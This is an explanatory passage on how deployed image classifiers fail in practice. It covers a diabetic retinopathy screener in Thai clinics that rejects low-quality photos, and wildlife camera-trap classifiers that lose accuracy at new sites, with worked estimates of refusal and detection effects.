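A system can also do harm by declining to answer. Google developed a network that checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied its use in 11 clinics in Thailand by observing the work and interviewing nurses.

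The system refused photographs that did not meet its quality standard. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that researchers found poor lighting led to ungradable images and frustrated users. They also found concerns about the time, cost and travel that screening could impose on patients. Slow internet connections caused further delays and sometimes led clinics to reschedule appointments.

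In its review of Thai screening, Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that the system rejected between 8% and 39% of images. The effect on patients could be larger than these figures suggest, because screening requires a usable picture of each eye. If the two pictures fail independently with probability r, the chance that at least one fails is

$$1 - (1-r)^2$$

This gives 15% of patients at the lower refusal rate and 63% at the higher one. Pictures taken in the same room tend to fail together, so the true shares would probably lie between these figures and the refusal rates.

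A later trial followed 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that 31.5% of them were referred because of diabetic eye disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images, so this figure is not the rate at which the system refused to grade images. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease, and a specialist checked every image as a safeguard.

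These clinics show that the harm of a refusal, as weighed in the reject rule, depends on where the system operates. A patient who lives next to a hospital may lose an hour, while one who needs a day's travel and unpaid leave may never return. The refusals probably prevented some wrong diagnoses, but to calculate that benefit, specialists would have to grade the refused pictures and compare their grades with those the network would have given.

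The evidence that lighting was a cause is stronger here than at Kenwood, because researchers watched the system in use at several clinics. But the study was observational, so it does not show how many refusals better lighting would have prevented. A clinic could find out by photographing the same eyes before and after changing the lighting.

### Animals at unfamiliar camera sites

Wildlife cameras, or camera traps, stay in one place and take a picture when something moves. They produce far more pictures than biologists can sort by hand, so biologists use neural networks to help. Because each camera has a fixed view, the same rocks and trees appear behind the animals. If one camera photographs mostly deer and another mostly coyotes, a network trained on their pictures can learn to recognise the scenery instead of the animals.

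*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) trained systems on wildlife camera pictures from a few sites and tested them at others, because a random test sample would have had the same backgrounds as the training pictures. The systems performed poorly at the new sites, and the classifiers had more trouble than the detectors. This may be because a detector only needs to find an animal against the scenery, while a classifier must also tell similar species apart.

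Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes falls catastrophically in a new region. They attribute this to changed backgrounds (a covariate shift) and to species absent from training (a semantic shift). To address it, they combine a general animal detector with a classifier trained on a smaller set of labelled pictures from the new region.

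Neither explanation is specific to darkness or foliage. A new site may differ in light, plants, camera angle and mix of species, so a drop in accuracy cannot be attributed to any one of these differences. Accuracy also does not show how confident the classifiers were in their wrong labels.

Wildlife camera pictures are often taken at night or show only part of an animal. *WildIng* (2026), a study of recognition across regions, used the Terra Incognita pictures from the American Southwest and another collection from the African savanna. The difficulties it lists for the American pictures include poor light at night, blur from slow shutter speeds, and animals partly hidden by plants or cut off by the edge of the frame. This list describes the pictures but doesn't measure how much each difficulty reduces accuracy.

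Preparing such collections can also remove the hardest cases. The African pictures in *WildIng* are crops around single animals that an automatic detector found with a confidence above 0.7. An animal half hidden in the grass may have scored lower and been left out of the test.

Suppose 1,000 animals pass a camera, 200 of them half hidden. The detector finds 760 of the 800 fully visible animals but only 100 of the half-hidden ones. If the classifier then correctly labels 90% of the detected animals that are fully visible and 60% of those that are half hidden, its accuracy on detected animals is 87%. The whole system, however, correctly labels only 74% of the animals that passed, and most of the difference comes from half-hidden animals the detector missed.

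Camera traps could provide better evidence about light and occlusion than they have so far, because one camera often photographs the same species by day and by night against the same background. Comparing these pictures within each site would remove much of the background's effect. People could also mark how much of each animal is visible, including in pictures where the detector found nothing. Researchers could then record the classifier's confidence in every wrong label.
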